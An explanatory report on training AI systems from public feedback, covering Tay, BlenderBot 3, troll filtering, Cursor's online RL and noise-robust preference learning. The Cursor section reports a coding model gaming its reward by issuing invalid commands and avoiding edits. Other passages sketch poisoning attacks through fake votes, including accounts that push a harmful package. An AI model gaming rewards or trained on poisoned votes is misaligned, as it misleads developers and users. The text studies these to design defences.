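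A regret guarantee does not protect against mistakes that all honest users share, because both the loss and the benchmark are based on their reports. If every honest user reports a bank's genuine fraud warnings as phishing, the best rule according to their reports is to block the warnings, and a filter that blocks them has no regret. Only someone outside the group, such as the bank, could show that the reports are wrong.

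## Systems that learned from the public: Tay, BlenderBot 3 and coding assistants

Christiano's guarantees rely on lasting accounts and many reports from each user. A chatbot on a public website may have neither, and some of its first visitors will try to make it say something offensive.

### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot aimed at 18- to 24-year-olds, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It was posting racist messages within hours, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee of Microsoft Research apologised and blamed a coordinated attack in which some users exploited a vulnerability. He said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

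Lee's statement doesn't establish that abusive users retrained Tay, though people often say they did. PCWorld noted that he did not say how the attack worked, although many people believed that Tay learned phrases when users told it to "repeat after me". eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills". Tay's website may have contributed to the belief in retraining. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* (2016) quotes the site's promise that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets".

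Tay may have just repeated what users told it to say. It may also have stored phrases and reused them with other people, or Microsoft's software may have adjusted the model's weights after each exchange. The remedy depends on which of these happened. If Tay only repeated phrases, Microsoft had no bad training data to remove and needed to block the command to repeat them instead.

eWeek adds that Tay went from parroting users to producing offensive messages of its own, which sounds like learning. But a chatbot's replies depend on the conversation so far, so hostile users can draw worse replies from a model whose weights never change. This seems to have happened with Meta's BlenderBot 3, whose weights stayed fixed while people talked to it. Paid reviewers found 2.4% of its replies inappropriate in hostile conversations and 0.6% in the rest.

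### The ratings BlenderBot 3 collected

In August 2022, Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, to adults in the United States. It could search the web and store notes on what a user had told it. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *BlenderBot 3* as learning "continually", but explain in a footnote that Meta trained it in large batches and did not update it online.

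Users could give any reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs down, a menu let them mark the reply as off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or bad for some other reason. The bot then apologised and sometimes asked them to write what it should have said.

Within days, *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported antisemitic replies and confusion about who was president. Meta AI's update that week, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), called the offensive replies painful to see but defended public testing. By then Meta had collected 70,000 conversations, and users had flagged about 290 of 260,000 replies (0.11%) as inappropriate.

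Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, checked the users' votes from the first three and a half months. They showed each reply in a sample to three crowdworkers and took the majority opinion.

| User's reaction | Replies | Share that crowdworkers considered good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
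| Thumbs down: off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
| Thumbs down: inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Thumbs down: nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Thumbs down: other | 5,195 | 70.5% |

If the crowdworkers were always right, about 10% of the thumbs up and 49% of the thumbs down were wrong, an overall noise rate of 30%. The true rate is probably lower, because a user who asked a question knows better than a stranger whether the reply answered it, just as recipients know better than SpamOrHam's voters whether they wanted an email. The thumbs down were still informative, since crowdworkers liked only half of the replies that users had rejected but more than four-fifths of the replies that got no vote.

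Xu and colleagues also separated adversarial conversations from ordinary ones, counting a conversation as adversarial if Meta's safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. This definition covers 26% of the conversations, but it is loose, because a single flagged message is enough in any conversation with fewer than 20 messages. It may also exaggerate the difference in the bot's behaviour between the two groups, if the bot's own unsafe replies counted towards the 5%.

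People who insulted the bot could still vote honestly. Crowdworkers judged 35.6% of the replies marked "off topic" in adversarial conversations to be good, compared with 38.8% in other conversations, so these votes were about equally reliable in both. A thumbs up was less informative in adversarial conversations, where it was associated with an increase in the share of good replies from 76.6% to 80.9%, compared with an increase from 84.8% to 91.7% in the others. A filter that discarded every vote from rude users would therefore lose many accurate complaints.

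The number of hostile users also depended on publicity. The few users Meta attracted with a small advertising campaign before the launch were much less hostile. After the press coverage, many conversations turned to divisive politics or to Meta and its chief executive. A company that measures its noise rate in a trial with little publicity may underestimate it badly.

### Telling helpers from trolls

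Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) simulated such a mixture of people in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* to study how a chatbot could learn from it. They divided 200 messages that crowdworkers had labelled as safe or unsafe among simulated users, with about ten messages each. Half of the users were "helpers", who label correctly, and half were "trolls". The researchers trained a small language model on the users' labels and tested it on 1,000 other messages with correct labels.

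The filters they compared all split the training data into parts and predict the labels in each part with a model trained on the other parts. One filter removes every message whose label disagrees with the prediction. Another removes all the messages of any user with too many disagreements. A combined filter removes those users' messages first, then any remaining messages whose labels disagree with the predictions.

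The table shows the final error rate, averaged over safe and unsafe messages. The perfect filter uses the researchers' record of which data came from trolls.

| What the trolls do | No filter | Remove messages | Remove users | Combined | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trolls | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Flip 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Flip 80% of labels on difficult messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
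| Label 80% of messages at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Call everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Call everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Write difficult unsafe messages and call them safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

Ju and colleagues found that removing users alone never did better than removing single messages, partly because it also discards the correct labels that part-time trolls supply. Combining the two methods improved results, and it lowered performance by only one percentage point when there were no trolls. These findings support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that methods that consider the whole user work best.

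A user's history helps because one disagreement with the model is weak evidence that the user is a troll. Suppose the model predicts the right label 80% of the time. It will disagree with 20% of a helper's labels, and with 68% of the labels from a troll who flips 80% of them. If half of the users are helpers, nearly a quarter of all disagreements involve a helper's correct label. But if the filter removes users with five or more disagreements in ten labels, it removes about 94% of the trolls and only 3% of the helpers.

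Methods for estimating rater reliability, such as Dawid and Skene's, compare people who judged the same item. Two users rarely have the same conversation with a chatbot, so here the model's prediction replaces the other raters. As a result, the filter may treat an honest but unusual user as a troll. If the model handles someone's dialect poorly, for example, its predictions will differ from many of that person's correct labels.

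The last row of the table shows a worse failure, involving users whom Ju and colleagues call "gaslight trolls". These users write unsafe messages that contain no obvious bad words, then label them all safe. A model that sees no correctly labelled examples of this kind will tend to agree with the trolls. The filter that removes single messages caught only 12% of the troll examples, and 71% of what it removed was legitimate. The paper doesn't explain why removing whole users gave the highest error even though everything removed came from trolls.

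A patient troll could defeat the other defences too. One of the paper's filters scores each label as

α × (trust in this label) + (1 − α) × (average trust in the user's other labels),

where the trust in a label is the probability that the model gives it. With α = 0.5, a false label with a trust of 0.2 scores 0.35 if it comes from a user whose other labels average 0.5. If the user has first built up an average of 0.9 with honest labels, the same lie scores 0.55. A filter that removes everything below 0.5 would then keep it. At nine honest labels for each lie, 1,000 lies about one topic would take 10,000 labels, which is tedious for one person but easy for a script with many accounts. Only a very selective attacker would accept this price, since the honest labels improve the model everywhere else.

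The test on real BlenderBot 3 data was small, with 527 user messages from 81 conversations. Scoring each message with the help of the user's other messages again found more bad ones at the same precision. But in this test the filter was used to detect low-quality messages, not false votes. The result confirms that rude users tend to be rude repeatedly, but it doesn't show whether dishonest raters are as easy to detect.

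### What Meta gained from the data

In June 2023, Meta followed BlenderBot 3 with a retrained model, BlenderBot 3x. Xu and colleagues first trained a reward model to predict whether people would consider a message good. The table shows how often its predictions matched the judgment of three crowdworkers, counting only messages on which all three agreed.

| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 94,428 votes from users, before the split into training and test data | 80.7% |
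| The same votes after removing unreliable users | 82.0% |
| 22,928 labels from crowdworkers, before the split | 88.8% |
| Crowdworkers' labels and filtered votes together | 89.2% |

Filtering the users closed about a sixth of the gap between free votes and paid labels. Some of that gap is an artefact, because crowdworkers also supplied the test labels. They had labelled both users' and the bot's messages, while users voted only on the bot's. Still, the votes added strikingly little once Meta had the paid labels.

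Meta then used the reward model to label the bot's past replies, and trained BlenderBot 3x to produce more replies like the good ones and fewer like the bad. Meta discarded positive examples from users who had written unsafe messages. In a test restricted to safe conversations, crowdworkers rated 94.4% of the replies good after three rounds, up from 85.3%. The public's thumbs-up rate rose from 2.12% to 3.47%, and its thumbs-down rate fell from 1.63% to 1.40%. In preliminary tests on a smaller model, training directly on users' votes brought little improvement, so the reward model was important.

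Better ratings did not make the bot safer. In the most hostile conversations, the small model gave safe replies 64.2% of the time before this training and 59.8% afterwards. Safety improved only when Meta added examples of when to change the subject and when not to. The share of safe replies then reached 99.6%.

Meta did not use the users' written corrections in this work. *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022), a companion study with paid participants, suggests that Meta left valuable information unused. According to Shuster and colleagues' summary of the results, an older BlenderBot gave good replies 33.2% of the time. Training on votes raised this to 37.8%, and training on corrections to individual steps, such as a better search query, raised it to 42.0%. Using both gave 47.0%. Unlike a thumbs down, a correction shows the developer which step failed, but it also lets an attacker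 write the text that the model learns to imitate.

### What developers now say about users' data

Training on the public's conversations has since become ordinary practice. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, states that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. If a user who has opted out rates a response with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. OpenAI does not train on data from its business products by default, but organisations can choose to share it.

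Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used to differ from its competitors by not training on chats, according to heise online's *Opt-out required*. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) asked consumer users to choose whether the company may train on their new or resumed chats and coding sessions. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) calls this a move from opt-in to opt-out. If users agree, Anthropic keeps this data for up to five years, as it does feedback. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company does not train on commercial customers' data by default, except for feedback they submit, and OpenAI makes the same exception.

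These are permissions, so they don't show how much either company relies on a thumbs up or how it checks for dishonest raters. The exception for ratings may make such checks harder, because when a user has opted out, the developer is allowed to use only the conversations they rated and so has less history for judging their votes.

Training is also hard to reverse. When a user opts out, Anthropic stops using their earlier chats in future training, but those chats remain part of training that has already begun and of models it has already trained. The same would apply if a developer later identified a user as a troll. To remove the influence of the troll's data, the developer would have to return to an earlier model or train again.

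### Coding assistants that retrain within hours

Some coding assistants learn from their users much faster. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which suggests the next edit as a programmer types. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Jain says most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid labels and release a new model every few months.

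In a simplified version of Cursor's method, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore maximises its expected reward by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. During training, it varies its behaviour at random, and each update makes rewarded actions more likely in proportion to their reward. This calculation requires data from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases new versions often.

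Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. The main gain was fewer unwanted interruptions. As in apple tasting, the model gets feedback only on the suggestions it makes. If it stops making a useful kind of suggestion, the mistake can be revealed only if random variation leads it to make one again.

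*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes similar training for Composer, Cursor's model for larger programming tasks. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, runs a set of tests and releases the new version if it finds no significant regressions. It can do this as often as every five hours. In Cursor's own comparison, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

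Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid a penalty by issuing one when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the number of edits was falling. In both cases the fault was in how Cursor converted users' feedback into a score, so the feedback itself could have been honest.

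Neither post discusses malicious users. Most programmers have little reason to accept bad code into their own work, but an attacker could use automated accounts to accept it in fake projects. Suppose that during one training cycle, honest users respond to 1,000 suggestions involving an obscure software library, while fake accounts accept 10,000 suggestions to install a harmful package with it. Tab receives about 33 million requests in two hours, so the fake responses would make up 0.03% of the total but 91% of the responses about that library. However, this kind of training can reinforce only suggestions the model has made itself, so the attacker would first have to write surrounding code that leads the model to suggest the harmful package.

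### Live updates and reviewed batches

Frequent updates let a developer fix mistakes before they affect many people. Cursor can respond to a fault within hours, whereas Meta published its retrained BlenderBot ten months after the launch. Meta could at least update the separate safety classifier that checked the bot's replies, without retraining the bot.

A developer that uses feedback sooner knows less about the raters who gave it. In the example of helpers and trolls, ten labels per user let the developer remove 94% of the trolls while losing 3% of the helpers. If the developer has to decide after one label, removing every user with a disagreement catches 68% of the trolls and loses 20% of the helpers. A live system can keep records of returning users, but this doesn't help against new accounts.

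A short cycle, like a spam filter's short window of past votes, is also easier to dominate with false votes. If a topic attracts ten honest votes a day, three false votes could form a majority in a five-hour cycle. One small update may do little harm, and later honest votes can reverse it, so the attacker would have to keep casting false votes. But frequent releases let an attacker see within hours whether the false votes are working. Google avoids this in Gmail by releasing several filter changes at once.

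Cursor's tests before each release are a compromise between the two approaches. They can catch an update that makes the model worse at programming in general, but are less likely to catch a change that affects one obscure library, for the same reason that RONI missed attacks on a single future email. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 had also looked good in the company's tests. Reviewing a batch before training gives people time to look for coordinated votes. However, experiments on language models show that a few poisoned votes can be enough to change a model's behaviour, and a reviewer who checks votes individually may not recognise them.

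## Errors in the preference labels that train language models

Even without an attacker, many of the labels that train language models are wrong or close to arbitrary. Most of these labels come from preference pairs, where a rater compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Raters misread answers, get tired, or have to choose between two answers that seem equally good to them.

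### From a comparison to a training signal

The standard way to learn from such comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score r and assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

When two answers have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of picking either one, and when the scores differ by 2, the chance of picking the higher-scoring answer is 88%. Under this model, even careful raters sometimes pick the lower-scoring answer.

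In RLHF, the developer first trains a reward model to predict the scores, by minimising the average over all pairs of

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. DPO skips the reward model. It defines an answer's score as β log(π/π₀), where π is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β sets how closely the new model must stay to the original. With these scores, the loss becomes

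−log σ(β log[π(winner)/π₀(winner)] − β log[π(loser)/π₀(loser)]).

Suppose β is 0.1 and answers A and B are each 200 tokens long. Training has made each token of A about 5% more likely than before and each token of B about 5% less likely. The two logarithms are then about 10 and −10, and the gap between the scores is 0.1 × 20 = 2. If A is labeled as better, the loss is 0.13. If someone flips the label, the loss is 2.13.

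Each pair's weight in the update to the gap is one minus the probability that the model gives to the labelled winner. In this example, the correct label moves the gap towards A with a weight of 0.12, while the flipped label moves it towards B with a weight of 0.88, more than seven times as much. At a gap of 4, the weights are 0.02 and 0.98. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the weight of a flipped pair in DPO approaches its maximum of 1 as the model becomes more confident in the opposite answer.

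Wrong labels therefore gain influence as the model improves. If 100 of 1,000 labels are flipped and the model favors the better answer by a gap of 4 on every pair, the 900 correct labels pull with a total force of 16 and the 100 wrong ones with 98. If the model can't distinguish the mislabeled pairs from the rest, it becomes less confident until the forces balance at 90%, and it still ranks the answers correctly. But if the wrong labels all concern something it can detect, such as one topic or pairs of very long answers, it can learn the errors.

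*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that a 10% increase in flipped labels can cut a model's win rate by 30%. The win rate is how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a comparison model.

### How often raters agree

Early RLHF studies reported a lot of disagreement over preference labels. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the raters who labelled OpenAI's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In *Training a helpful and harmless assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time.

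If every pair had one right label and two raters each erred independently with probability e, they would agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 73% would mean each rater is wrong 16% of the time, and 63% would mean about 25%. These estimates are too low if raters tend to make the same mistakes, and too high if some of their disagreements come from different preferences.

Recent figures are somewhat higher, though they come from different tasks. In *TaP* (2025), human raters agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs, while language model raters agreed with one another on more than 90%. Higher agreement doesn't mean the models are more accurate, since they may share the same biases. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares several labelling methods and reports two agreement rates for each. People working without AI tools reached 81% and 76%, and language models alone reached 75% and 63%. The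 models reached 93% and 84% when people guided them and the system retrieved similar examples for each pair.

Raters can also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, had ten participants repeat 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in only 68.0% of cases. They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer "much better", but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then used only the "much better" labels to test their models.

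A person with a fixed preference who mistakenly chooses against it 20% of the time would also repeat a choice 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. With only 75 comparisons, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. Even so, the result suggests that much of the disagreement between raters may come from people who would answer differently on another day.

### What the noise estimates measure

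*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives noise estimates for five datasets that developers often use.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Samples | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
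| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues take the range as evidence that noise in some datasets is close to 50%, but nobody checked the labels by hand. The percentages are the share of samples flagged by Cleanlab, a program based on the method in Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang's *Confident Learning* (2021). Cleanlab uses a classifier's predictions for examples the classifier was not trained on. Roughly, it flags a label if the classifier is at least as confident in the other label as it usually is for examples that carry that other label. The percentages therefore depend on how well the classifier can predict the labels, as well as on how many are wrong.

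The format of the data probably explains much of the gap between the datasets. Pan and colleagues use labels for single answers. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF contain ratings of individual answers, which the researchers converted to "high" or "low". HH-RLHF and SHP contain comparisons, and the paper does not explain how these became labels for single answers. The 321,600 samples from HH-RLHF are exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in its training set, which suggests that each pair became one "good" answer and one "bad" one.

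If so, even perfect raters would appear to make many errors. Suppose they always choose the better of two randomly drawn answers. An answer that is better than 60% of the alternatives wins 60% of its comparisons and loses 40%. A classifier that measured its quality exactly would predict "good" every time and disagree with 40% of its labels. Averaged over answers of every quality, this ideal classifier would disagree with 25% of the labels, although none of them is wrong. A classifier whose predictions were unrelated to quality would disagree with half. The estimates for HH-RLHF and SHP lie between these two values, so they could arise even if the raters made no errors.

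The low estimates are just as hard to interpret. The test results for HelpSteer imply that about 90% of its high-or-low labels are the same, so a model that always predicted the more common label would disagree with only about 10% of them. The 3.6% for HelpSteer and the 47.8% for SHP are therefore not directly comparable. Both show how often a classifier confidently disagreed with a label, which may be because the rater made a mistake, people differ, or the classifier is poor.

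### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

The correction for class-dependent noise also works for preference pairs if labels flip at random. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label flips with the same probability ε, below one half. If L is the DPO loss with the label as given and L′ is the loss with the two answers swapped, robust DPO minimises

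[(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.2, this is 1.33L − 0.33L′. In the example with a gap of 2, a correct label has a loss of 1.33 × 0.13 − 0.33 × 2.13 ≈ −0.54, and a flipped label has a loss of 2.79. Over many labels, 80% of them correct, the average loss is 0.13, the same as the ordinary loss without noise.

An older method, conservative DPO, uses 0.8L + 0.2L′ instead, which penalizes the model for being more than 80% sure of any label. The table compares how strongly one pair affects training under each method at a flip rate of 0.2. The last column shows FA-DPO, which Xu and colleagues propose for flip rates that vary. A negative number means that training on the pair moves the model away from the pair's label.

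| Probability the model gives to the labelled winner | Ordinary DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.12 |

A confident wrong pair (bottom row) pulls harder under robust DPO than under ordinary DPO, because the method adds the same amount, ε/(1 − 2ε), to the pull of every pair. This works only when there are many similar pairs, because the correct labels then outnumber the flipped ones and their extra pull more than cancels that of the flipped ones. But a large language model can often fit each pair separately, and the corrected loss has no lower limit, so the model can keep reducing it by becoming more certain of every label, including the wrong ones.

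Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the trained model's error shrinks in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n), where ε is the share of labels flipped, n the number of pairs and d the number of parameters. The number of examples needed therefore grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)², as it does for spam labels. The proof covers only simplified models whose scores are linear in fixed features, and it assumes that the training answers are varied enough. In experiments with randomly flipped labels, on film reviews and on Anthropic's data, robust DPO outperformed ordinary and conservative DPO.

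The proof also assumes that the developer knows ε. Suppose people would choose answer A over answer B 90% of the time if they made no mistakes, but a fifth of the labels flip, so 74% of the labels favour A. The table shows the probability for A that robust DPO would learn from many such labels.

| Assumed ε | Learned probability that A is preferred |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 74% |
| 0.1 | 80% |
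| 0.2 (correct) | 90% |
| 0.26 | 100% |
| 0.3 | no stable value: the model keeps growing more certain |

If the assumed error rate ε is too low, part of the bias remains, while too high a value makes the model overconfident and eventually unstable. For example, if 74% of people really preferred A, setting ε to 0.2 would exaggerate that majority to 90%. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues tune ε by cross-validation, but the held-out labels contain the same kinds of errors as the training labels. As with the newsletter that divided its recipients, no one can tell from the labels alone how much of the disagreement is error.

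### Flip rates that vary from pair to pair

Raters are more likely to slip on some pairs than on others, for instance when both answers are long. FA-DPO therefore gives each pair its own flip probability ε and minimises

−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)],

where p is the probability that the model gives to the labelled winner. A small logistic regression estimates ε from the lengths of the two answers, how predictable their text is, and how far apart the model scores them. Training alternates between this regression and the language model.

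As the earlier table shows, a pair that contradicts a confident model has only a weak effect on training under FA-DPO. At ε = 0.5 it has no effect, and above 0.5 it moves the model in the opposite direction, so the method treats the label as reversed. A model that is confidently wrong may therefore fail to learn from the labels that could correct it, which makes the start of training important. When Xu and colleagues left out an initial phase that prepares the flip estimates, accuracy in one test fell from 97–99% to 77–85%.

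The researchers tested the method by flipping labels themselves. They used a randomly initialised logistic model to give each pair a flip probability, adjusted the model so that the desired share of pairs was above a threshold, and flipped those pairs. The table shows how often a small language model then ranked unflipped test pairs from UltraFeedback correctly.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
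|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

When 40% of the labels were flipped, robust DPO did worse than both ordinary DPO and guessing, because the flips were not random. FA-DPO lost hardly any accuracy. With the larger model Llama-3.1-8B and the same share of flipped labels, FA-DPO reached 78.9% accuracy, compared with 65.0% for ordinary DPO.

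But the test strongly favours FA-DPO, because Xu and colleagues used a logistic model to choose which labels to flip, and FA-DPO uses the same kind of model to find them. They made the task harder by giving FA-DPO only the lengths of the answers. Still, they flipped every pair above the threshold, so the errors followed a fixed rule, which is much easier to learn than a tired rater's mistakes. The top row is better evidence of how FA-DPO would perform on real data, since it uses the original labels. FA-DPO's lead over the best of the other methods tested was 2.3 percentage points in that row, and its win rate was no better than ordinary DPO's.

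Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, looks for labels that contradict those of similar answers instead of estimating a flip rate for each label. It matches labelled answers to the reward model's predictions using optimal transport, a technique for matching two sets of items with the smallest total mismatch. The mismatch is larger if the two texts differ in meaning or if the label differs from the prediction. Ordinary optimal transport has to match everything, so the model must also fit the wrong labels. SelectiveRM matches only a share κ of the data and ignores the rest for that training step. For example, suppose nine of ten similar answers are labelled "helpful" and one is labelled "unhelpful", and the model predicts "helpful" for all ten. Matching nine of them with the smallest mismatch leaves out the one labelled "unhelpful".

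The researchers flipped 20% of the training labels in the three datasets with low noise estimates. Compared with ordinary training, SelectiveRM reduced the reward model's mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best competing methods were almost as accurate, with errors of 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062. When the researchers used the reward models to train a language model with seven billion parameters, its share of safe answers on one test of harmful requests rose from 72.7% to 74.5%.

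Pan and colleagues justify their method by arguing that noise varies from item to item, but in these tests they flipped "high" and "low" labels at the same rate, and in other tests they used two fixed rates. They also left out HH-RLHF and SHP, where they estimate the noise is worst. They recommend setting κ to one minus the noise rate that Cleanlab estimates, which for SHP would mean ignoring almost half the data at each step, whether or not the labels are wrong. They acknowledge that the method may fail if errors follow a consistent pattern. It has the same problem with annotators who sincerely hold a minority view, because their labels also contradict those of similar answers.

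### Disagreement as information

All these methods assume that each pair has one true preference and that any other label is an error to average out or remove. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) splits this into three assumptions: people have a preference about the answers, the labelling task captures it, and combining the labels of people who disagree recovers the true signal. Critics have mostly disputed the third. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) summarises research that traces disagreement to ambiguous wording and to differences in interpretation and values, as well as to mistakes.

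A single reward model can almost erase a minority preference. Suppose 70% of people like short answers and 30% like detailed ones, and everyone labels correctly. The Bradley–Terry model fits this with a score gap of log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The optimal language model under both RLHF and DPO then multiplies the original odds of a short answer by

(0.7/0.3)^(1/β).

If half the model's answers were short before training, 70% would be short afterward at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the odds of a short answer would be about 4,800 to 1, so nearly everyone would get one. All of these labels are honest, unlike the merchant's false reviews or the spammer's votes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) adds that training on combined labels rewards a model for a decisive choice just as much when the raters were sharply divided as when they were nearly unanimous.

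Developers can instead keep every rater's labels and learn several reward functions, each for a group of people with similar tastes. They can then personalise the answers, much as a mail service combines a global filter with personal ones. This approach requires data that record who chose what. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) uses two such datasets, PRISM and Community, in which people from varied backgrounds rated answers to their own prompts. PRISM has 1,500 participants from 75 countries. MaxMin-RLHF, a method covered in *Hidden Consensus*, instead looks for answers that are best for the worst-off group. If the majority scores three answers 10, 3 and 7 and the minority scores them 2, 9 and 7, a weighted average can favour the first answer, while MaxMin-RLHF picks the third.

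Group models have their own drawbacks. Each group supplies fewer labels, so random labeling errors have more effect. A rule that protects the worst-off group would also protect a group of saboteurs if the model treated them as a minority. And with few labels per item, a developer can't be sure that a minority exists. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that models trained on majority votes about offensive posts were overconfident about the posts on which raters disagreed. The paper suggests that reward models have the same problem, but did not test this. It also acknowledges that with only three raters per post, a two-to-one split may mean only that one rater misread the post.

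Asking the same raters twice can help show whether disagreement is noise or a real difference in preference. Suppose 70% of the labels for a pair favour A. If everyone prefers A but chooses B by mistake 30% of the time, people will repeat their own choice only 58% of the time. If 70% firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B, they will repeat it every time. Two different raters will agree 58% of the time in both cases. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports 68% self-agreement, which is much closer to the first case and gives some support to the view that disagreement is noise. But this is an average over 75 comparisons, which could easily include a few on which people firmly differ, such as those about values.

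*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that raters sometimes answer without having any underlying preference, so some of the unstable choices may not be slips. Neither averaging nor group models will help with such pairs, because there is no preference to recover. It would be better to let raters say that the answers are equally good, and to give those pairs little weight.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* gives a more practical reason to keep conflicting preferences apart. Reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to pick up irrelevant signals such as text formatting. Writing down beforehand what counts as better for each pair improved the labels and avoided this problem. The written criteria also make the developer's choice visible, though they don't settle whose preference should prevail.

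### Testing without right answers

Spam researchers also had to deal with mistaken labels, but they could judge a label by whether the recipient had wanted the message. For many language model prompts, no answer is best for everyone, so there is no set of correct labels to test a model against.

As with spam filters, random errors in the test labels only shrink the measured differences between reward models, while errors that raters share can reverse them. If raters tend to pick the longer answer even when it is less useful, a reward model that learns to favor longer answers can score higher than one that ranks answers correctly by usefulness.

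Researchers who flip labels themselves avoid the problem by treating the original labels as correct. But a language model produced UltraFeedback's original labels, so success on that dataset means recovering that model's labels. Xu and colleagues and Pan and colleagues also used language models to judge the answers of the models they had trained. Their results show that the methods can undo errors of a known kind, but not that people would prefer the resulting models' answers.

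A more informative test keeps several human labels for each pair. *PLC-DPO* (2026) does this with 10,461 pairs from the MultiPref dataset, divided into pairs on which all raters agreed, pairs with a dissenting minority, and pairs that raters most often called a tie. A good reward model should be confident about the first group and much less confident about the last. Even unanimous labels can be wrong, though, if the raters don't know enough to recognise the better answer.

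## Malicious feedback in language model training

Most of the methods above are designed for raters who make mistakes or disagree. A malicious user can also choose an error to teach the model and repeatedly vote for responses that contain it. Rando and Tramèr (2023) showed that poisoned preference data can weaken a model's safety training. Most research on such attacks assumes the attacker can write the answers in the training data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) instead studied how much harm an ordinary user could do.

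### What one user's votes can change

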